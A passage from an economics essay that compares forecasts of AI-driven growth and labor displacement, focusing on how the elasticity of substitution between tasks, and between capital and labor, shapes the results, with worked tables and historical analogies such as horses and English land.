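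The estimate of automation's past contribution changed even more, from 134 percent of productivity growth in January to 87 percent in March. The summary of a February seminar by Jones and Tonetti put automation's share of past economic growth at "around half".

The forecasts for the slower future barely changed while σ fell from 0.5 to 0.2, partly because Jones and Tonetti refit the rest of the model to past data each time, so the other values changed along with σ. But in the long run, growth went from exploding even in the baseline variant in January to leveling off at 19 percent a year in March. In the model, growth explodes if a single measure of how strongly it feeds on itself is above 1. This measure fell from 1.40 in January to 0.95 in March, which is so close to 1 that small changes in the data could reverse the conclusion about the distant future.

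The faster future became even faster after March, although a lower σ should have slowed it. Something else in the model must have changed enough to outweigh the lower σ.

Simpler calculations show the effect of σ more directly. If AI could do an unlimited amount of cognitive work, and that work accounts for a third of output, the ceiling formula from growth theory puts the maximum gain in output at about 19 percent at σ = 0.3 and 50 percent at σ = 0.5. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) also reports a 19 percent gain, from Jones's summer 2026 article, but that figure assumes AI replaces half of all inputs. Under the same formula, this implies a σ of about 0.2. At σ = 0.3, the gain would be 35 percent.

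Even examples within one talk can use different values of σ. In the May slides, Jones says unlimited software would make the economy 2 percent richer because software makes up 2 percent of output. Equating the gain with software's share is correct at σ = 0.5, but at σ = 0.2 the gain would be only 0.5 percent.

### Does σ or the pace of automation matter more?

Bayesian Investor accepts that weak links slow growth in the model but expects people to stop being the weak links soon. The post predicts robots that can do general labor as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Its main evidence is that the length of tasks AI systems can complete is rising rapidly, a trend it expects to extend to physical work. On this view, the elasticity between tasks stops mattering for human labor once machines can do all the tasks that growth requires.

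Jones and Tonetti's own equations offer a way to test this. If capital's share of income stays stable, income per person grows as fast as A. With people improving by 0.5 percent a year and no other productivity growth, the required automation rate is

automation rate = (1 − σ) × (growth − 0.5 percent)

| Growth in income per person | Rate needed at σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
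| 10% | 8.6% | 6.7% | 4.8% |
| 30% | 27% | 21% | 15% |

Growth of 30 percent would require automation about 9 to 16 times as fast as the historical rate of 1.7 percent. The choice of σ changes the required rate by less than a factor of two, but estimates of the future pace of automation differ by much more. If people's share of tasks fell from 19 to 1 percent in ten years, the automation rate would be about 29 percent, enough for growth above 30 percent even at σ = 0.1.

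Bayesian Investor attributes the model's slow growth almost entirely to the elasticity, but these figures suggest that the assumed pace of automation matters more. The calculation assumes, however, that capital's share stays stable, which requires machines to improve or multiply fast enough to handle all their new tasks. In Korinek and Suh's model, investment could no longer keep up once automation passed 18 percent a year.

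σ matters much more if automation stops short of the last tasks. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may resist automation for decades include caring for a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. If people kept 5 percent of tasks and machines did the rest without limit, output would rise by 40 percent at σ = 0.1, 3.6-fold at 0.3 and 20-fold at 0.5. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth depends on, so the dispute is partly about which jobs an economy can do without.

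History supports a slower pace. Jones points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the 2005 race that showed they were possible, and that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. These examples are weaker evidence of how fast a technology would spread if it could itself do much of the work of adapting other machines to new tasks.

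Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, identifies several things missing from the January draft that could make growth faster:

- Research improves machines at all tasks in the same way, whereas companies have strong reasons to direct it at the tasks that hold them back.
- The model has no separate loop in which AI improves AI.
- AI systems that work like additional employees could make up for the slow growth of human labor.
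- AI may change how research works, so parameters estimated from past decades may no longer apply.

The March version's computer-industry scenario partly addresses these points because machines improve much faster in it, but it keeps the old relationship between research spending and ideas. If research spending had to grow by only 2 percent a year, instead of 3, for ideas to grow by 1 percent, and everything else stayed the same, the measure of how strongly growth feeds on itself would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4. Growth would then eventually explode even in the slower future.

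Coey's last proposal concerns substitution within a task. Jones and Tonetti assume that a better computer never makes a person better at a task the person still does. If people do the difficult tasks with AI, as many workers now do, better AI would directly strengthen the weak links. Growth could then be faster even if the number of tasks that machines do alone did not increase.

In some models, automation slows down. In *Data-Driven Automation*, people's share of tasks eventually shrinks according to a power law, so the percentage of remaining tasks automated each year keeps falling. Growth in that model still explodes despite this slowdown, but wages stagnate in the long run.

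### Ten-year estimates that barely depend on σ

Forecasts for the next decade often use a simpler method. According to Jones and Tonetti, Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) finds that AI will raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over ten years, or less than 1 percent in total. In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and calculated an increase of 0.7 points a year, or about 7 percent over the decade.

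Acemoglu's approach estimates the productivity gain from AI by multiplying the share of the economy's costs that AI affects by the average saving on those costs. If AI makes tasks that account for 5 percent of costs 15 percent cheaper, the gain is 0.75 percent. An exact calculation with a CES function gives 0.77 percent at σ = 0.3 and 0.88 percent at σ = 2, so even this large difference in σ changes the result by only about 0.1 percentage points. By the same multiplication, the gain would reach 7 percent if, for example, AI saved 35 percent on tasks that account for 20 percent of costs.

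The tenfold gap between the two estimates therefore comes from different assumptions about how many tasks AI will affect and how much it will save, not from different assumptions about substitution between tasks. σ matters only when the savings are large enough to change how the economy divides its spending. The method also depends on its list of affected tasks, and a list based on what AI could do in 2024 will be too short if AI can do much more within the decade.

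### Simulations that start from AI capabilities

*GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, links advances in computing power and algorithms to the automation of tasks, and automation to output. Jones and Tonetti list it among the works that highlight the possibility of explosive growth. Its forecasts depend on the chosen parameters and policies, which users can change in an interactive version. This makes the model useful for finding out which assumptions lead to explosive growth, but running it doesn't provide evidence for those assumptions.

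*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) also starts with possible paths for AI's capabilities. Its model covers 2026 to 2030 and includes the time that displaced workers spend looking for jobs in other occupations. In the most modest of its three scenarios, AI raises unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points by 2030 and GDP growth by less than 0.5 percentage points. The other two, "substantial" and "extreme", assume faster change. The working paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, and Anthropic sells AI systems, though Jones has also written some of the most cautious forecasts in this literature.

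### Remote work and the pandemic

During the pandemic, the economy suddenly relied much more on remote work and less on in-person work. Matthew Barnett (2025) used this shift to infer how easily remote work substitutes for other work, the kind of substitution that AI might require. He forecast a large rise in output if AI automates remote work.

This is close to Jones and Tonetti's calculation for cognitive tasks, which they define as anything a remote worker with a computer could do. If those tasks account for a third of output, unlimited AI labor would double output only if σ between cognitive and other tasks is about 0.63. A tenfold increase would require a σ of about 0.85. Both are far above the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use, so the quality of the pandemic evidence matters a lot.

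A published reply to Barnett raises two objections, extrapolation and endogeneity. Extrapolation is a problem because the pandemic changed the amount of remote work by far less than unlimited AI labor would. An economy may cope well with somewhat more remote work and somewhat less of other work, but still run short of builders and nurses if remote work becomes almost free.

Endogeneity here means that other forces changed remote work and output at the same time. People stayed home because of infection and government orders, not because remote work had become cheaper. Governments also supported incomes, and shoppers bought more goods and fewer services. If output stayed high for these reasons, attributing this to remote work will make the estimate too high.

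Much of the shift to remote work during the pandemic changed where people did their tasks without replacing one task with another. An accountant who works from home, for example, still does accounting. The pandemic is therefore better evidence about how easily work can move online than about whether plentiful online work can make up for a shortage of physical work.

### The forecasts compared

| Simulation | Elasticity | Where it comes from | Assumed path of automation | Forecast |
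|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, slower future | 0.3 between tasks | Estimates of the capital-labor elasticity, treated as an upper bound | Machines improve as in US private business since 1950 | Growth of 2.5% by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, faster future | 0.3 between tasks | Same | Machines improve as in the computer industry since 1987 | Explosion around 2060, unless some tasks always need people |
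| Acemoglu | Has little effect on the result | Not needed for small savings | AI affects a limited share of tasks within ten years | Less than 0.1 points of extra productivity growth a year |
| Aghion and Bunel | Has little effect on the result | Not needed for small savings | Larger effects within ten years | 0.7 points of extra productivity growth a year |
| *GATE* | Depends on the settings | Model parameters | Follows from computing power and algorithms | Depends on the settings, with explosive growth possible |
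| Barnett | Between remote and other work | The shift to remote work in the pandemic | AI automates remote work | A large rise in output |

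## How far past estimates carry over to AI

These forecasts use elasticities estimated from a period when machines could do only part of what people do. In December 2025, Trammell and Patel accepted that the capital-labor elasticity (σ) had been below 1 throughout that period, but argued that full automation would raise it above 1. If they are right, even a perfect estimate from historical data would be a poor basis for a long-run forecast.

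### What full automation would change

Trammell and Patel give reasons to think σ was low in the past without relying on any single estimate. Inventors have mostly tried to save labor rather than capital, which suggests that labor was the scarce input. And if σ had been above 1, growth should have sped up as technology improved, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries.

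Trammell and Patel define full automation as a state in which machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and capital is abundant. People might still work, even at high wages, but production would no longer need them. An extra robot would then be useful without an extra worker, so robots would stay valuable as their number grew. Trammell and Patel do not predict a date, but they cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose combined answers gave a 25 percent chance of machines that could do all human work by 2058 and a 50 percent chance by just after 2100. AI has advanced quickly since the survey.

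Past estimates can't refute a claim about a machine that didn't exist when economists made them. Yet we can infer little from that claim about the years before full automation, the focus of Albrecht's reply. He finds it plausible that AI will make substitution easy, but a σ above 1 measures how income shares respond to more capital at a particular point, not where the economy ends up. He describes a middle period in which capital's share of income rises to perhaps 60 or 70 percent and then levels off, with workers earning the rest.

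He argues that capital's share can approach 100 percent only if the return on one more machine stays above a hurdle no matter how many machines there are. The hurdle is the return savers demand plus depreciation. The progress that makes AI a better substitute for workers also makes existing hardware obsolete quickly, which raises the cost of owning it. He suggests depreciation of 30 percent a year for AI hardware, which gives a hurdle of 33 percent if savers want 3 percent.

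This objection is weaker than it looks, because the income a machine must earn is a percentage of its price, and that price is falling. Suppose a machine costs $100 and must earn $33 this year to be worth buying, mostly because its price will drop by 27 percent. An equally good machine will cost $73 next year and must earn only $24. The income from each machine can fall by 27 percent a year without stopping investment. Physical wear and scarce land or energy are more serious obstacles, since falling machine prices don't remove them.

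### The case for carrying the past forward

In *You are not a horse*, Albrecht (2026) recalls that the economist Wassily Leontief feared in the early 1980s that machines would replace workers across the economy. Computers have since taken over much office and factory work, but people spent the savings largely on things that still needed workers. Most US consumer spending went to goods in 1929, but about two thirds now goes to services, where workers receive a larger share of each dollar.

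If σ is below 1, the tasks left to people should gain value as machines make everything else cheap. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025), an article from the International Monetary Fund, notes that two centuries of new technology have not led to ever-rising unemployment. This record is the strongest argument for applying past estimates to AI, because it holds for machines as different as power looms, tractors and computers.

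Some of Albrecht's other evidence is less convincing. The US industries that buy the most software pay workers 67 percent of their value added, compared with 55 percent in the industries that buy the least. But an industry may buy a lot of software because it employs many office workers, so the comparison doesn't show that software protects labor's share.

The history of horses shows how a long record can mislead. The US horse population grew from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920, while railways and steam engines spread. An economist with data from those 80 years could reasonably have concluded that horses and machines were complements. By 1960, only about 3 million farm horses and mules were left. Albrecht points out that horses had basically one job, while people can move to other work and customers can spend the money they save on it. This protects workers as long as there is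 some other work that machines can't do as cheaply.

Historical evidence supports a low elasticity of substitution between tasks more strongly than a permanently low elasticity between capital and labor. Labor stays scarce only while some essential tasks need people, and estimates of σ can't show how long that will remain true.

### Small price changes and very large ones

Most estimates come from modest differences in wages or prices, while forecasts concern machines that become many times cheaper. A simulation by Bontadini and colleagues shows the danger of extrapolating from one to the other. In their data for 2011 to 2019, the price of information and communications technology fell 0.6 percent a year. When they apply their estimates to a fall of 10 percent a year, the technology's share of costs reaches zero within 30 years and labor's share rises.

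A share of zero would mean that firms stopped using the technology just as it became almost free. The zero comes from the formula, which subtracts the same amount from the share for each further 10 percent fall in price. If the elasticity had stayed at 0.59, the estimate for labor and this technology, the technology's income per dollar of labor income would have fallen by about 70 percent over the 30 years. Data with such small price changes can hardly show which formula is right.

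The elasticity can also change as machines become abundant. Trammell gives an example in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for the research group Forethought. In it, people get satisfaction of 10(1 − e^(−K)) from an amount K of machine-made goods, and 1 − e^(−L) from an amount L of goods that need human work. Each good's price is proportional to the satisfaction one more unit adds. If L stays at 1 while K grows, spending changes as follows.

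| Amount of machine-made goods (K) | Spending on them per dollar spent on human work |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | $8.24 |
| 1 | $10.00 |
| 5 | $0.92 |
| 10 | $0.01 |

From 0.5 to 1, spending shifts toward machine-made goods, as it would with a σ above 1. After that, people have nearly all the machine-made goods they want, and spending shifts to human work. An economist with data only from the first stretch would wrongly predict that spending would keep shifting toward machine-made goods.

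Trammell and Patel describe a similar limit in production. If each worker can operate only so many machines, extra machines are useless until engineers design better ones. In both examples σ falls as machines accumulate, which favors workers. Having to extrapolate over large price changes is therefore a reason to be less certain, but not by itself a reason to expect mass displacement.

### When the production function changes

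A stronger reason for doubt is that new technology can change the relationship that economists estimated. This happened to land in England during the Industrial Revolution. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, study wages and population from 1250 to 1870. In the simplest version of their model, the wage is

wage = (1 − α) × A × (land / workers)^α

where A is productivity and α measures the importance of land. Between 1300 and 1450, plague cut the population in half and real wages rose substantially. As the population recovered, wages fell again, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. One stable relationship can explain more than three centuries, including one of the largest shocks in history.

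The relationship broke down after 1760. Steam power ran on coal, so producing energy no longer took large amounts of land. The numbers of workers and machines grew very fast while land rents rose only modestly, so Bouscasse and colleagues infer that α fell rapidly. When α is lower, population growth reduces wages less. Doubling the population cuts wages by 29 percent if α is 0.5, but by only 7 percent if α is 0.1. Productivity growth rose from about 2 percent to 5 percent per decade, and much of the faster growth in output came from the falling importance of land.

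In this formula, the elasticity of substitution between land and labor is 1 for any value of α, so knowing that elasticity exactly in 1750 would not have been enough to predict the change.

ParrotRobot, a pseudonymous engineer who implements AI systems, applies this history to AI. A part of the economy that needed little land grew until land no longer limited the whole. A sector made up of AI systems and the chips, power plants and robots they depend on could likewise grow until labor no longer limited the economy, if it needed little labor, even if σ stayed low everywhere else. If such a sector started at 2 percent of the economy and grew by 30 percent a year while the rest grew by 2 percent, it would be as large as the rest after about 16 years.

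That would require a supply chain that needs few people, and today's still needs many. Complex equipment is expensive largely because of the skilled work that goes into it. ParrotRobot gives the example of MRI scanners, whose manufacturers must spread the cost of specialized equipment and expertise over a small number of machines. If skilled work became free, ParrotRobot argues, the capital stock could grow faster than ever before. For comparison, South Korea's capital stock grew by about 13 percent a year at the peak of its boom.

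Customers would also have to keep spending on the new sector as its output became cheap, which they didn't do with computers after 2000.

The comparison with land has limits too. Coal replaced land mainly as a source of energy, whereas people do thousands of different kinds of work. England's transition took generations, and growth never came close to 30 percent a year. The episode is good evidence that a scarce input can lose its importance, but it provides little evidence about how quickly AI could make labor less important.

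Within firms, AI might also change how tasks fit together. An online shop does some of a store's tasks more cheaply and no longer needs others at all. Bontadini and colleagues acknowledge that such changes could push their elasticities above 1 and reverse the rise in labor's share that they simulate. This is the most important reason to doubt that past estimates apply to AI, because estimates of σ describe a given way of organizing production.

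### Short-run and long-run elasticities

Firms take time to respond to prices, so an elasticity measured over one year is usually lower than one measured over ten. In the industry and factory data, long-run estimates are clearly higher than short-run ones but still well below 1. The main exception is the county study of tax breaks for equipment, in which the implied elasticity rose above 1 by 2010.

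The problem is much worse for AI, because its price is falling fast and firms have had only a few years to react. Suppose the long-run elasticity between AI and labor is 3 and AI becomes 27 percent cheaper relative to wages each year. Each year, firms close only 15 percent of the gap, measured in logarithms, between the amount of AI per worker they use and the amount they would like at current prices. An economist who compared the total change in AI use with the total change in price would get these results.

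| Years of data | Measured elasticity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1.6 |

After three years, AI and labor would look like gross complements, and AI's income would have fallen relative to labor's, even though the two are strong substitutes in the long run. Bontadini and colleagues give a similar warning about income shares. The data understate the long-run response until firms have built up organizational capital, such as new procedures, skills and working relationships. Low estimates from the first years of AI use are therefore weak evidence that substitution will remain difficult.

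### Will people keep paying for human work?

Customers may prefer people for some work even if machines can do it equally well. Concertgoers, for example, want to see human performers. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects spending to move toward a "relational sector", where human involvement is part of what customers pay for. In experiments that Albrecht describes, people valued an artwork more when others could not buy the same one, by 44 percent if a person made it and 21 percent if AI did.

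Albrecht also cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over 75 percent of the long-run shift between sectors to rising incomes rather than changing prices. As societies became richer, they bought more services. Trammell, in an objection Imas reproduces, argues that the spending of today's rich is a poor guide to spending in a much richer society. The budget of a wealthy person in medieval England wouldn't have shown how an ordinary American spends money now.

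In his Forethought essay, Trammell gives several reasons why demand for human work may not keep labor's share high. Time is limited, so an evening at a concert means giving up other entertainment, which AI may make far better. New products also compete with old ones. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over 50 percent of US soda sales in 1940 to less than 20 percent today, although many people still like it and the company controls the supply. The sectors where human performance matters most are also small. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 percent of US GDP, and wages in the sector make up less than 0.6 percent.

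Albrecht responds that if 15 percent of spending still goes to services such as elder care, surgery and live performance, and at least 30 percent of that pays for human work, labor's share can't fall below 4.5 percent. He calls this a lower bound, but it holds only if both assumptions do. Even if labor's share dropped from 60 to 4.5 percent, total labor income would rise as long as output grew more than 13-fold.

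Recent US history partly supports Trammell. He cites a 2023 study by Hubmer, which found that richer households spend more of their budgets on labor-intensive goods and services. Labor's share fell anyway, because firms kept finding new uses for capital. Trammell concludes that demand for human work will slow the decline in labor's share but not reverse it. This seems the better reading of the evidence so far. However, health care and education are much larger than the arts, and nobody knows how many patients and students would choose a machine.

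### Why σ alone doesn't give a speed

Even if everyone agreed on the elasticity between AI and labor, it would not show how soon AI could displace workers. With the range of tasks AI can do held fixed, the CES function implies

yearly growth of AI income / labor income = (σ − 1) × yearly fall in AI's price relative to wages

with both rates in logarithms, so that a 27 percent fall counts as 0.315. Suppose AI earns $4 for every $100 paid to workers. The table shows how many years it would take for AI to earn as much as workers do.

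| AI-labor elasticity | Price falls 10% a year | Price falls 27% a year | Price falls 38.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | Never | Never | Never |
| 1.25 | 122 | 41 | 26 |
| 1.5 | 61 | 20 | 13 |
| 2 | 31 | 10 | 7 |
| 3 | 15 | 5 | 3 |

The elasticity of 0.89 and the 27 percent fall in chip prices are estimates from Luduvice and Pinheiro, and 38.5 percent is Bontadini and colleagues' figure for AI model prices adjusted for capability. The $4 is an assumption. At σ = 1.5, the wait ranges from 13 to 61 years, depending only on the price.

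Researchers can't narrow the range of elasticities much either. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models developing economies, uses values from 0.8 to 1.6 because there are no direct estimates for AI in Latin America. If the price of AI fell 27 percent a year, AI income would shrink relative to labor income by about 6 percent a year at an elasticity of 0.8, but would equal labor income in about 17 years at 1.6. Even then, wages would not necessarily fall, because in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* more AI reduces wages only at elasticities above about 3.

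The "never" in the top row is also not certain, because the formula leaves out new capabilities. Suppose AI's growing range of tasks raised its income relative to labor's by 20 percent a year, in addition to the effect of prices. At σ = 0.89 and a 27 percent yearly fall in price, AI would then catch up in about 22 years, almost as soon as it would at σ = 1.5 without any new tasks.

### What sets the pace in practice

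The table assumes that firms respond to lower prices immediately. If they close only 15 percent of the gap each year, as in the earlier example, then with a 27 percent price fall the wait grows from 5 to more than 12 years at σ = 3, and from 20 to about 37 years at σ = 1.5.

Much of this delay comes from investments other than AI itself. Bontadini and colleagues describe a factory that adopts flexible manufacturing, where the same equipment makes many different products. Besides installing new machines, the factory has to change people's jobs, its agreements with suppliers, how information moves and how it rewards employees, and a mistake in one area can undo the benefits of the others. AI could shorten the delay if it learned to do some of this coordination, for example by monitoring supplies or spotting where employees' incentives conflict with the firm's goals.

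Rules and legal responsibility can slow the adoption of AI even when it is cheap and capable. Albrecht notes that a chatbot demonstration can appear overnight, but a hospital takes much longer to change who is responsible for medical decisions. In surgery or aviation, a single error can cost far more than AI saves on labor, so a lower price for AI may change very little. If regulators later allowed AI to work there without supervision, employers could switch to it suddenly. An elasticity estimated under the old rules would not show when that would happen or how many jobs it would affect.
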